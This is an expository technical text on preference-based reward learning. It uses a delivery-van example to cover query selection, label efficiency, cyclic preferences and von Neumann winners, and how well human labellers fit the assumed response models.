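In practice, the program often has a pool of possible queries and can afford only a few. The simplest way to choose is at random. Another is disagreement, the rule Christiano and colleagues used, which is to ask where several reward models differ most about the label. A third is information gain, which measures how much the answer is expected to reduce the program's uncertainty about the reward. For each query, the program calculates

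information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction),

where each prediction is one model's probability for the label, and H here stands for entropy, the uncertainty of a label in bits. Entropy is 1 bit for a probability of 50% and 0 for a certain answer.

Suppose the van's program has two equally plausible models, one in which B is worth 1 and one in which it is worth 1.5. In both models, A is worth 2 and C is worth 0.

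| Query | Preference for the first option if B is worth 1 | If B is worth 1.5 | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | 88% | 88% | 0 |
| A or B | 73% | 62% | 0.01 bits |
| Five slow deliveries, or three fast ones and two broken parcels | 27% | 82% | 0.23 bits |

The last query gives more than 20 times as much information as the second. Selecting queries by disagreement would lead to the same choice, since this is the only query for which the models predict different winners. But the two methods can lead to different choices. If one model gives an option a 51% chance and the other gives it 49%, the answer gives only about 0.0003 bits, even though their predicted winners differ. Under both models, the oracle answers almost at random, so either answer provides very little evidence for one model over the other.

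Information gain is hard to calculate for neural networks because it requires many plausible models. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, reduced the computation by tracking uncertainty in only 200 dimensions of the network's parameter space. They compared five methods of representing uncertainty on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 queries per task. Information gain was the only selection rule that did at least as well as random selection with all five methods. This fits the earlier finding by Christiano and colleagues that selecting queries by disagreement was sometimes worse than selecting them at random.

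Their better reward models did not produce clearly better policies, however. After training, the policies from all the active methods performed about equally well, matching or falling slightly short of a policy trained on the true reward. A program can learn much about the reward that does not change which action is best.

*UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore favours pairs of segments whose predicted reward is both high and uncertain. In a comparison on difficult robot manipulation tasks, this rule did better than selecting queries by disagreement or entropy. Across all ten tasks in the paper, removing the rule reduced the success rate, averaged over training, from 76% to 69%. However, the rule may never select a good trajectory that the current reward model underrates.

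### Label savings measured in 2026

The largest reported reductions in oracle labels come from replacing some of them with a model's labels. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) first labeled every pair with a small model that scores how well an image matches a description of the task, such as "open the door". The program keeps a label if it roughly agrees with the current reward model, reverses it if it contradicts the reward model very strongly, and sends some of the cases in between to the oracle. The oracle's answers also help retrain the small model.

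On most of eight robot manipulation tasks, this method needed half as many oracle labels to match PEBBLE, a standard method that gets all its labels from the oracle. On three harder tasks, it saved between 64% and 80% of the labels. Reusing a small model already adapted to a related task raised the saving to between 75% and 90%, in the best case cutting the number of labels from 25,000 to 2,500. Choosing which pairs to refer to the oracle accounts for only part of the saving. When the program referred random pairs instead of uncertain ones, it did worse than the full method but could still beat PEBBLE with the same number of oracle labels.

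Ghosh and colleagues do not say whether a person or a program gave the labels in their main experiments. It was probably a program, since few people would label 25,000 pairs for each of five runs. In a separate test, where Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large vision-language model, gave the labels, their method used half as many labels as an existing method and got comparable or better results.

Unlabelled experience can also replace labels. When Yang and colleagues cut the number of labelled pairs from 2,000 to 200 on four tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, performance fell by only about 10%. A program gave these labels by comparing true returns. On three datasets with human labels, their method scored higher than two other methods on two datasets and slightly lower than one of them on the third, but they did not measure how many labels it saved there.

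Zhou and Biyik also generated the labels for their main results from the true reward, as did Nabail and colleagues. Both papers report performance for a given number of labels instead of a percentage saved. The evidence that careful methods need fewer labels is therefore fairly good when the labels come from an oracle that follows the assumed response model, or something close to it, but much weaker when they come from people. None of Zhou and Biyik's five methods predicted crowd-sourced human labels well, which they attribute to differences between the labellers' preferences.

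### What the bounds leave out

In all these experiments, the researchers could check progress against a true reward or a measure of success hidden from the agent. Outside the laboratory, developers may have neither. A theorem may guarantee that a policy is probably ε-optimal after a certain number of labels, but developers then cannot measure the policy's return to confirm this, to decide when to stop asking for labels, or to choose between two versions of the algorithm. The reward model's accuracy is a poor substitute, as Tien and colleagues showed with the spinning robot arm.

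The developer can ask the oracle to compare trajectories from the new and old policies. But this measures only how often the oracle prefers the new policy, and a policy that takes the short cut can be preferred in most comparisons while having a lower average reward.

The bounds also assume that the response model is right. Wang and colleagues require a known link function whose slope never falls below α, and their counterexamples show that without these conditions the best policy can be impossible to identify. If a slow delivery is worth 1.5 and the dispatcher gets 10% of comparisons wrong regardless of the gap, the interface can favour the short cut, as an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model does.

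The interface is also less likely to reveal the error. Comparing A with C would expose it, because the dispatcher's answers would not match the fitted gaps. But the interface compares every trip with the same reference trip, so if the reference trip ended in B, the dispatcher never compares A with C.

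## What is the best policy when no reward function fits the labels?

Guarantees for learning from labels usually assume that the oracle compares hidden returns. But some labels don't fit any return, and collecting more labels or choosing better questions doesn't change that. The best policy then can't be defined as the one with the highest expected return. Researchers have proposed several other definitions, each with a drawback.

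### Labels that rule out a reward

Suppose the van can reach a second customer by a bridge, a tunnel or a ring road. The dispatcher ranks the three trips on speed, on parcel condition and on fuel use.

| Trip | Speed | Condition | Fuel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Tunnel | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Ring road | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

The dispatcher prefers whichever of two trips is better on at least two of the three features. The bridge beats the tunnel on speed and condition, the tunnel beats the ring road on speed and fuel, and the ring road beats the bridge on condition and fuel. A reward function that fit these preferences would have to give the bridge a higher return than the tunnel, the tunnel a higher return than the ring road, and the ring road a higher return than the bridge, which is impossible. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision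 Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) credits May (1954) with observing that preferences based on several features often form such cycles. The dispatcher's rule counts features and ignores how much the trips differ on each. If the dispatcher instead put a price on every minute, scratch and litre of fuel and compared the totals, the preferences would not form a cycle.

Voting can produce the same cycle, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. Suppose the firm's owner cares only about speed, the customer only about condition and the accountant only about fuel. Each has a consistent ranking that a return could represent. But two of the three prefer the bridge to the tunnel, two prefer the tunnel to the ring road, and two prefer the ring road to the bridge. If each label comes from one of the three at random, each of these preferences appears 67% of the time.

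A program that fits the Bradley-Terry model to these labels will still produce a reward, but which trip ranks highest depends on how often each pair is compared. If every pair is compared equally often, all three trips get the same return. If most comparisons are between the bridge and the tunnel, the bridge comes first and the tunnel last, whereas if most are between the tunnel and the ring road, the tunnel comes first and the ring road last.

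Incomparable pairs, such as the late parcel and the dented box, cause a different problem. Any single return has to rank the two or make them equal. If they were equal, a small refund on the late parcel would make it the better one. A dispatcher who still cannot rank them after the refund did not consider them equal.

Finally, the dispatcher may rank whole trajectories consistently, but in a way that no sum of single-step rewards can reproduce. Suppose a wardrobe comes in two boxes and the customer wants them to arrive together. The dispatcher ranks the possible deliveries from best to worst: both fast, both slow, fast then slow, slow then fast. The second box should therefore be fast if the first was fast, and slow if the first was slow. If the reward for the second delivery can't depend on the first, no reward function fits this ranking.

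A larger state that records how the first box arrived solves this problem, because the second reward can then depend on it. But when preferences depend on much of the history, the number of states can grow very quickly. Drago and colleagues instead approximate the ranking with rewards for single steps. Their method jointly chooses a utility for each trajectory and a reward for each step, so that the utilities respect the ranking and the summed rewards are as close as possible to the utilities. They prove that using the approximate rewards loses at most 2√η in utility, where η is the remaining squared error.

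For the wardrobe, with utilities from 0 to 1 and a gap of at least 0.1 between neighbouring trajectories, η is 0.30 and the bound is 1.1. The bound is larger than the range of utilities, so it guarantees nothing. One of the equally good solutions puts "fast then slow" first, although the dispatcher ranks it third.

### A mixture that no policy beats

The von Neumann winner is the usual answer to cycles. It comes from a game in which two players each choose a policy without seeing the other's choice. Each policy produces a trajectory, and the oracle compares the two. Each player's payoff is their probability of winning minus ½, so the game is zero-sum. Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee a payoff above 0. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, each can guarantee at least 0 by choosing a policy at random with the right probabilities, and a policy randomized in this way is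 called a von Neumann winner.

For the three trips, let b, t and r be the probabilities of taking the bridge, the tunnel and the ring road. Assume the dispatcher applies the two-out-of-three rule without error.

- Against the tunnel, the bridge wins and the ring road loses, so b must be at least r.
- Against the ring road, the tunnel wins and the bridge loses, so t must be at least b.
- Against the bridge, the ring road wins and the tunnel loses, so r must be at least t.

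If the wins are equally reliable, the only solution is to take each route a third of the time. If some are more reliable than others, the probability of each route is proportional to the margin between the other two. Suppose the bridge beats the tunnel 90% of the time, while the tunnel beats the ring road and the ring road beats the bridge only 60% of the time. The margins above ½ are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, so the von Neumann winner takes the ring road two thirds of the time and each of the others one sixth. The ring road gets the most weight, even though the bridge has the most convincing win, because it loses only to the tunnel, and an opponent who often chose the tunnel would lose heavily to the bridge.

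*Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) gives two advantages of the von Neumann winner: it is the Condorcet winner (an option that beats every other option more than half the time) whenever one exists, and adding copies of an existing option makes no difference to it. Methods such as the one in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) look for a regularised version of this solution. This approach was developed largely for language models.

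One drawback is that the van has to choose its route at random, and whichever route it takes, the dispatcher would have preferred another. Another is the computation required. Xu and colleagues leave von Neumann winners out of their analysis because finding one usually involves an exponential number of policies. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) gives algorithms whose data, time and memory requirements grow only logarithmically with the number of policies, but they are for problems in which the agent's choice does not affect the situations it faces next.

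### Winning more often or earning more

The von Neumann winner also does not depend on how much better or worse an outcome is, except where this affects the labels. In the original delivery problem, with error-free labels, the risky route wins 60% of comparisons however low the return for a broken parcel (C) is. If C has a return of −100, the risky route averages −38.8 and the safe route still has a return of 1, but the von Neumann winner always takes the risky route.

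The criterion is only partly responsible, because these labels would be the same whether C were worth −100 or 0. Comparing longer trajectories can reveal the difference. Suppose the dispatcher compares weeks of five deliveries by their total return. If C is worth 0, a week on the short cut beats a week on the main road whenever at least three of its deliveries are fast, which happens 68% of the time. If C is worth −100, the short cut wins only when no parcel breaks, which happens 8% of the time. The von Neumann winner can therefore change with the length of the trajectories the oracle compares, even if the firm's goal stays the same.

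Noise can also make the win rate sensitive to the size of the loss. With Bradley-Terry labels and β = 1, the safe route has the higher expected return when the return of C is below −0.5, and it wins more often when that return is below about −0.71, so the two criteria disagree only between these values. But the original problem returns if the dispatcher is more reliable, because when β is above 1.61 the risky route wins more than half the time however bad a broken parcel is. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that maximising the Bradley-Terry probability of winning is not, in general, the same as maximising the reward. They instead use the logistic function when estimating the margins from labels, so that the program recovers differences in reward and not just probabilities of winning.

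Xu and colleagues prove that policies can form a cycle even when the comparisons are error-free and a reward fits the labels perfectly.

| Policy | Possible returns | Expected return | Wins against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 always | 3.0 | Bold, 60% of the time |
| Bold | 5 (40%) or 2 (60%) | 3.2 | Uneven, 64% of the time |
| Uneven | 4 (60%) or 1 (40%) | 2.8 | Steady, 60% of the time |

Bold has the highest expected return, but Steady usually beats it. The von Neumann winner among these policies uses Steady about 41% of the time and each of the others about 29%, for an expected return of 3.0. That is 0.2 less per episode than Bold, but the mixture avoids losing more than half its comparisons. A cycle among policies is therefore not evidence that no reward function fits the labels. Only a cycle among trajectories shows that, and because noisy labels can produce such a cycle by chance,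 the program has to rule out chance first.

### Markov decision contests

Most work on von Neumann winners compares whole episodes of a fixed length. Colaço Carr and colleagues propose the Markov decision contest, which compares single steps instead and allows the interaction to continue forever. It adds to an MDP\R a preference margin M, which measures how strongly the user prefers one state-action pair to another. Swapping the two pairs flips the sign of M. An ordinary MDP is the special case in which M is the difference between the two pairs' rewards, but M can also represent cyclic preferences.

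To compare two policies, the model takes a random step from the long run of each and averages the margin between them. In symbols, let x(s, a) be the fraction of time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, and x′ the same for policy π′. Then π is optimal if, for every π′,

Σ x(s, a) × x′(s′, a′) × M((s, a), (s′, a′)) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of state-action pairs.

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that some stationary policy is optimal, even among policies that can remember the whole history. A stationary policy uses the same action probabilities every time it visits a state. For example, a van that takes the bridge, the tunnel or the ring road each day could rotate through them in order, which requires memory. Choosing a route at random each day, with equal probability, uses each one just as often in the long run and therefore does just as well. In an ordinary MDP,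 a deterministic stationary policy would be enough, but here every fixed route loses to another.

A linear program can also find an optimal policy exactly, in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. For 20 states with two actions each, the program has 61 variables and 101 constraints, whereas the standard method would use a table of just over a million deterministic policies. The program can be this small because the fractions x(s, a) satisfy one simple equation per state, which requires the agent to enter each state as often as it leaves it.

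Both results assume that the transitions are unichain, meaning that under any fixed choice of actions, the environment has only one set of states in which the agent can remain forever. Two cities with no road between them would violate this condition, because a van would stay in whichever city it started in.

The assumption about preferences is more restrictive for many applications. The user must be able to compare two steps without knowing what came before or after them, and the strength of each preference must be a number that the model can average. Markov decision contests can therefore represent the cycle among the three routes, but they can represent the wardrobe preference only if the state records how the first box arrived.

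For problems too large for the linear program, the same paper introduces Hedged Policy Iteration. It starts with a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random, then repeats three steps:

1. It measures how often the current policy visits each state-action pair.
2. It scores each pair by its average margin over the policy's own steps, and estimates the long-term value of each action from these scores.
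3. It raises the probability of actions with high values and lowers the probability of the others.

Standard methods can estimate values from the scores as they would from rewards, but the scores change with the policy. If the van mostly uses the bridge, the ring road scores well. Once it mostly uses the ring road, the tunnel scores well, and once it mostly uses the tunnel, the bridge scores well again. Because the policy may keep cycling like this, the algorithm returns a policy that matches the average of all its rounds. If the transitions are also aperiodic, which excludes environments that repeat with a fixed period, the amount by which any other policy can beat this average shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

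The researchers tested two neural-network versions, HPI and HPI-Clip, on 13 simulated control tasks with episodes of up to 2,048 steps, running each ten times. They compared both with SPPO, a method by Swamy and colleagues (2024) that receives a preference signal only at the end of an episode. In 11 of the tasks, the margin was the difference between two ordinary rewards. HPI-Clip learned more efficiently than SPPO on seven of these and less efficiently on one, while HPI did better on six and worse on one.

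Only the other two tasks had cyclic preferences. In one, which involved a walking robot, height was preferred to speed, speed to stability and stability to height, so the optimal policy spent a third of its time on each. Both versions learned more efficiently than SPPO on both tasks. They still did so with preference models fitted to 100,000 comparisons, although the compared trajectories came from earlier runs that had access to the true margin.

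The experiments give stronger evidence that feedback on single steps helps in long tasks than that the method handles many kinds of cyclic preference. In most environments, performance fell as SPPO averaged its feedback over more steps. But a human labeller would find it very tiring to judge thousands of separate steps.

### Borda scores

A simpler approach is to turn the preferences back into numbers. The Borda score of an option is its average probability of beating an option drawn at random from the whole set:

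B(i) = (1/K) × Σ P(i beats j),

where j runs over all K options and an option beats itself with probability ½. At least one option always has the highest score, even if the preferences contain a cycle. Because each option has a single score, an agent can add the scores along a trajectory as it would add rewards.

However, the scores depend on which options are in the set. Suppose that, of three options, option 1 beats each of the others 60% of the time and option 2 beats option 3 75% of the time. Option 1 scores 0.57 and option 2 scores 0.55, so option 1 wins. If the firm lists option 3 twice, the scores become 0.575 and 0.60, and option 2 wins even though option 1 still beats every other option. The von Neumann winner is option 1 in both cases.

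In the setting of Tsuchiya and colleagues, where the agent compares two options at each step, the cost of learning is its regret against the best fixed policy. The first version of their paper left a gap between the best guarantee and the lowest regret they could prove unavoidable. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, a revised version of the same paper, close it up to logarithmic factors. When the agent knows the transition probabilities and the number of episodes T is large enough, the lowest achievable regret is about

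(H³SK)^(1/3) × T^(2/3),

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states and K the number of options. The average regret per episode therefore shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/3), and halving it takes eight times as many episodes. An agent that sees numerical losses needs only four times as many. With 20 states, three options and episodes of ten steps, the formula gives 60,000 episodes for an average regret of 1, a tenth of the highest possible loss. This ignores constants and logarithms.

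Learning from labels leads to more regret here because the most informative comparisons are often bad choices. If the choice has no effect on the next state, the agent minimizes its loss by picking the best option twice, but comparing an option with itself gives no information. To estimate the scores, the agent has to compare random pairs, including poor options, and incurs a loss each time. When the pair also affects the next state, a comparison made to gain information can lead to worse states for the rest of the episode. The revised lower bound includes this effect, which raises the regret by a factor of H^(1/3).

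The algorithm that achieves this rate must solve an optimisation problem over the whole environment in every episode. A faster algorithm updates each state separately, but its guarantee is worse by a factor of H^(1/3)K^(2/3). If the agent must also learn the transitions, both guarantees gain only terms that grow more slowly than T^(2/3). Tsuchiya and colleagues leave objectives based on Condorcet winners to future work.

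### Better under every compatible utility

Under the definitions so far, there is always a best policy, although the labels may not contain enough information to justify choosing one. Drago and colleagues take a more cautious approach, in which one policy dominates another if it has a higher expected utility under every compatible utility. A utility is compatible if it ranks the trajectories in the same order as the preferences do.

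Infinitely many utilities may be compatible, but for a complete ranking Drago and colleagues reduce checking whether one policy dominates another to a short test. The test adds up each policy's trajectory probabilities in order from the best trajectory to the worst. A policy dominates if its running total is never below the other's and is above it at least once.

For a complete ranking, this is the same as the stochastic dominance of Fürnkranz and colleagues, under which neither delivery route dominates. The risky route's total is 0.6 higher after A but 0.4 lower after B. The test works because each of these differences multiplies one gap in utility. If u is the utility, the risky route's advantage is

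0.6 × (u(A) − u(B)) − 0.4 × (u(B) − u(C)).

The ranking requires both gaps to be positive but does not fix their sizes, so the advantage can have either sign. If the running totals never favoured the safe route, no positive gaps could make the advantage negative.

Dominance can still rule out some policies. Suppose a second short cut ends in A half the time, in B a tenth of the time and in C otherwise. Its running totals are 0.5, 0.6 and 1, while those of the first short cut are 0.6, 0.6 and 1, so the first dominates the second. But the program still needs another question or another criterion to choose between the first short cut and the main road.

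The test takes time proportional to the number of trajectories. With 20 states, two actions and ten steps, there are up to 40¹⁰ trajectories, or about 10¹⁶, so the test is practical only for very small problems.

Incomparable trajectories make the problem harder because a compatible utility must then give each trajectory several numbers. For example, a perfect delivery could have the values (1, 1), a late parcel (0, 1) and a dented box (1, 0), where the first number measures punctuality and the second condition. The perfect delivery ranks above the other two, which are incomparable because each is better on one measure. Drago and colleagues prove that constructing a compatible utility with the fewest possible numbers is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Allowing more numbers than necessary makes the construction much easier.

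When some trajectories are incomparable, they count one policy as dominating another only if it does so under every complete ranking that respects the known preferences. They have no polynomial-time algorithm for testing this and conjecture that the problem is hard. That seems too pessimistic if the size of the problem is the number of trajectories. It is enough to check every set that contains, along with each of its trajectories, all the trajectories better than it. Finding the set on which a policy does worst relative to the other is the maximum closure problem, which a minimum-cut algorithm solves in polynomial time. The number of trajectories would remain the main obstacle.

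### When does an optimal policy exist?

When preferences are incomplete, several policies can be undominated. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) proves that an optimal policy may not exist even when preferences are complete. Its model, the Direct Preference Process, assumes neither a reward nor Markov transitions and uses preferences between probability distributions over trajectories, called gambles. A policy is optimal if, from every history that can occur, its gamble is at least as good as that of any other policy.

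They give an example in which the preferences rank every pair of gambles without a cycle, but no policy is optimal. In a version with the van, the dispatcher prefers whichever plan uses the short cut least before the van leaves, even if the traffic turns out to be clear. Once the van meets clear traffic, the dispatcher prefers whichever plan uses the short cut most, so no policy is best both at the depot and on the road.

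A condition called consistency prevents this. If gamble G is at least as good as gamble F, consistency requires that it remain so when we replace the same share of each with a third gamble. Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that if the preferences are complete, transitive and consistent, some policy without randomness is optimal. The agent can also recognise an optimal policy by checking that, at every history, no single action followed by the same policy gives a better gamble. This test generalises the Bellman equation to problems without a reward.

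Consistency is weaker than the conditions for a reward. By the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, preferences between gambles come from expected returns exactly when they satisfy two further conditions in addition to being complete and transitive. Convexity strengthens consistency by requiring that mixing in a third gamble never removes or creates a preference. Interpolation requires that if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. (The reward in this theorem may depend on the whole history.)

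A tie-breaking rule satisfies consistency but not interpolation. Suppose the dispatcher always prefers the plan with the lower chance of a broken parcel and considers speed only when the chances are equal. A certain slow delivery is then worse than a certain fast one but better than any gamble with some chance of a broken parcel, so no gamble between a fast delivery and a broken parcel is exactly as good as the slow delivery. Under any finite penalty for a broken parcel, a small enough chance of breakage is worth taking for speed, so no reward can express the rule for every possible gamble.

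A reward may still give the right policy in a particular environment. The shortcut breaks 40% of parcels, so any return below −0.5 for a broken parcel keeps the van on the main road. A designer who knows that all the relevant risks are large can use an ordinary MDP, but has to recheck the penalty if a much safer shortcut opens.

An optimal policy may also need more memory than the agent has. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that an agent that remembers only certain features of the past can be optimal only if histories with the same features always share an optimal action. In the wardrobe example, a driver who doesn't know how the first box arrived can't act optimally, because the second box should arrive fast in one case and slowly in the other.

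### The case for keeping a reward

These alternatives solve real problems, but a reward function is more compact, which is useful even when it fits the labels imperfectly. With 40 state-action pairs, a reward function contains 40 numbers, whereas a Markov decision contest may need 780 margins. The program has to learn those margins from labels, so the contest can be harder to learn even though it can be solved in polynomial time.

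Planning is also simpler with a reward, because each step has a value that doesn't depend on which other policy the agent might face. Drago and colleagues describe planning with general utilities over trajectories as intractable, and think easier computation is a reason to accept some error from using rewards. Whether it is worth accepting depends on the size of the error, which was large for the wardrobe.

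Transfer to new conditions is a weaker argument for using returns than it first appears. If the short cut starts to break six parcels in ten, a program needs no new labels, whether it has returns for the three endings or only the dispatcher's preferences between them. With preferences alone, the risky route now wins 40% of comparisons, so the von Neumann winner switches to the main road.

The advantage is clearer when a new outcome appears. Suppose the program has learned the dispatcher's preferences among 100 endings, and a parcel is stolen for the first time. If a return explains those preferences, measuring the gap between a stolen parcel and one familiar ending is enough to predict how a stolen parcel compares with the other 99. Under general preferences, each of those comparisons could go either way, and the dispatcher may have to compare a stolen parcel with all 100.

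## Do human labellers answer as the assumed oracle would?

A program can recover returns from labels only if it knows how the oracle turns returns into answers. The usual response model assumes that the oracle

- scores a segment by adding up the rewards in it
- makes errors at a rate that depends only on the gap between the two scores
- makes each error independently of the others
- is a single judge with one fixed reward
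- answers sincerely, without trying to steer the result.

People depart from all five assumptions, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Adding up rewards or judging decisions

Suppose the van receives a reward of −1 for each block it drives, and the customer is six blocks away. In one clip the van drives two blocks towards the customer, and in another it drives two blocks in the opposite direction. Both clips have a return of −2, so a dispatcher who adds up rewards would choose between them at random. A real dispatcher would almost certainly prefer the clip in which the van gets closer.

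Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge a segment by its regret, which measures how far it falls short of the best available behaviour. (This is the regret of one segment, whereas the regret of a learning algorithm adds up over many episodes.) Let V\*(s) and Q\*(s, a) be the values of states and actions under the best policy. The regret of a segment τ is

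regret(τ) = Σ [V\*(sₜ) − Q\*(sₜ, aₜ)],

where the sum runs over its steps. The response model then applies the logistic function to the difference in regret instead of the difference in return:

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(τ₂) − regret(τ₁)))).

When transitions are deterministic, the regret of a segment equals V\*(start) − (R(τ) + V\*(end)), so it depends partly on where the agent ends up. The clip in which the van approaches the customer has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 4) = 0, and the other has a regret of −6 − (−2 − 8) = 4. The regret model therefore gives the first clip a 98% chance of being preferred.

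The two models can also favour opposite segments. In an example from the same paper, one car is speeding towards a wall when the clip ends, and another scrapes a wall but escapes a crash. The summed reward is higher for the car that is about to crash, because the crash happens after the clip ends.

Regret doesn't depend on luck. In the delivery problem, the short cut is better by 0.2 on average, so every trip on it has a regret of 0, even if the parcel breaks, while a trip on the main road has a regret of 0.2. An error-free dispatcher who judged by regret would prefer a broken parcel on the short cut to a slow delivery on the main road. If a slow delivery were worth 1.5, the same dispatcher would prefer the slow delivery. The labels would thus identify the best route, which error-free labels based on returns can't do. Knox and colleagues prove more generally that regret-based labels determine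 which policies are optimal, with or without errors. But this dispatcher must already know how often parcels break on the short cut, and so has already solved the problem the program was supposed to solve.

To find out which model describes people better, the researchers recruited labellers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They taught the labellers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, in which each move gave a small negative reward, reaching the destination gave +50, and hitting a sheep gave −50. After playing the game, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers excluded people who failed a comprehension test or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 labels from 50 people. Because they had set the reward, they could calculate the summed reward and the regret of every clip.

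The regret model predicted the labels better, with an average loss of 0.57 on labels not used to fit it, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the actual labels, so neither model predicts individual answers well. This is partly because the labels include ties, on which no model can have a loss below 0.69. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more.

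The regret and summed-reward models both led to near-optimal policies with about 180 labels or more, but with 18 to 90 labels the regret model did so more often. The researchers had collected some of the labels specifically to help the summed-reward model, so the comparison, if anything, favoured it. However, the study used a single deterministic task, and the labellers had learned the reward beforehand, so it is evidence about how people apply a reward they know. A labeller who can't easily tell good decisions from bad ones may judge clips differently.

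*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers a program that receives labels based on regret but treats them as if they were based on summed reward. The number it fits to each step is then, in effect, the negative of that step's regret. In the delivery problem, the short cut gets 0 and the main road gets −0.2, so the program chooses the right route. But these numbers reflect only which route was best, so the program would still choose the short cut even if that route started to break six parcels in ten.

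### Changing the labellers to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to answer according to a chosen preference model, instead of looking for one that already described their answers. They used the same kind of delivery game and compared each intervention with a control group.

| Change | Target model | Did the labels move towards the target? | Did the fitted reward lead to better policies? |
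|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's score | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Display each clip's score | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach people to calculate the score | Summed reward | Yes | No, worse |
| Teach people to calculate the score | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then use another | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Teach it in one game, then use another | Regret | No | Yes |
| Reword the question | Summed reward | Slightly | Yes |
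| Reword the question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing people the scores had a clear effect, but it requires knowing the reward, so it can't help in practice. Teaching people also worked while they stayed in the same game. When they moved to a new game, those who had learned to calculate regret labelled much as the control group did. The researchers suspect that this group was tired, since its members reported more trouble staying focused than those who had learned the simpler sum. The control group's labels were also already close to the regret model, which left less room for improvement.

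The easiest change is to reword the question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage people to add up rewards, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to judge by regret. In a version of the game with random tunnels, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to try to make people count lucky and unlucky outcomes, but this wording significantly moved the labels towards regret. This suggests that a designer can change what labels mean by changing a few words, but can't reliably predict how the meaning will change.

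The display experiment had about 40 people in each condition, but the other results come from groups of nine or ten. The researchers also judged the improvement in policies from performance curves, without a statistical test.

### How consistent are people?

Most of the recent measurements of consistency come from people comparing chatbot answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked ten people to repeat 75 comparisons after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 (68%). The rate was 74% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The Bradley-Terry model predicts a difference in this direction, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

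If a labeller picks the better option with probability p, two independent answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)², so a match rate of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8. This slightly understates the labellers' reliability, because switching to "about the same" counted as a mismatch. The study then used only the strong preferences to fit and test its reward model. That removes many inconsistent labels, but if the Bradley-Terry model is right, it also removes the close comparisons whose errors are most useful for measuring small gaps.

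Human labellers often disagree with each other about which option is better. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was higher for law and science than for art and daily life. *TaP* (2025) found nearly 80% agreement among human labellers on 300 pairs. People could disagree this much even if they wanted the same things. Two labellers with the same reward who each independently picked the better option 80% of the time would agree on only 68% of pairs.

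The paper on research reports treats 71.4% as a practical upper limit on how accurately any model trained on the labels can predict them. This limit is too low. If each expert picked the better report 83% of the time, two experts would agree on about 71% of pairs, but a model that always picked the better report would match 83% of the labels.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people should disagree less when the two options are further apart in value. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examined this with MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts and two crowd workers compared each pair of chatbot answers. It divided the pairs into three equal groups by how much the two chatbots differed in overall quality. The experts' majority label differed from the crowd workers' on 48% of pairs from the most closely matched chatbots, 50% in the middle group and 51% from the least closely matched. This is evidence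 against an error rate that depends only on the gap in value between the answers, although the difference in the chatbots' overall quality is a rough guide to that gap.

### Errors that do not cancel

Errors that the labels share don't average out as more labels accumulate, whereas independent errors do. Suppose the dispatcher is distracted in half the comparisons and picks the clip on the left in those. When paying attention, the dispatcher prefers a fast delivery to a slow one 73% of the time. If the fast delivery is always on the left, the dispatcher picks it 87% of the time overall, and the fitted gap in return is 1.9 instead of 1. If the program randomises the order, the distracted choices no longer favour either delivery, but the overall figure falls to 62% and the fitted gap to 0.5, which is still too small.

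Fatigue could have similar effects, because a tired labeller may make many related errors in a row. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether changes in a labeller's state during a session systematically distort the labels, and whether the distortion persists through training. A program could check for this by asking some of the same queries early and late in a session.

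People also use the available answers differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged the appearance of images. Some never declared a tie, while one did so in more than a quarter of comparisons, so a tie does not mean the same thing from every expert. Their scoring varied even more, with extreme scores making up from 10% to 81% of an expert's scores. The experts agreed more when comparing images than when scoring them one at a time, which supports the usual choice of comparisons.

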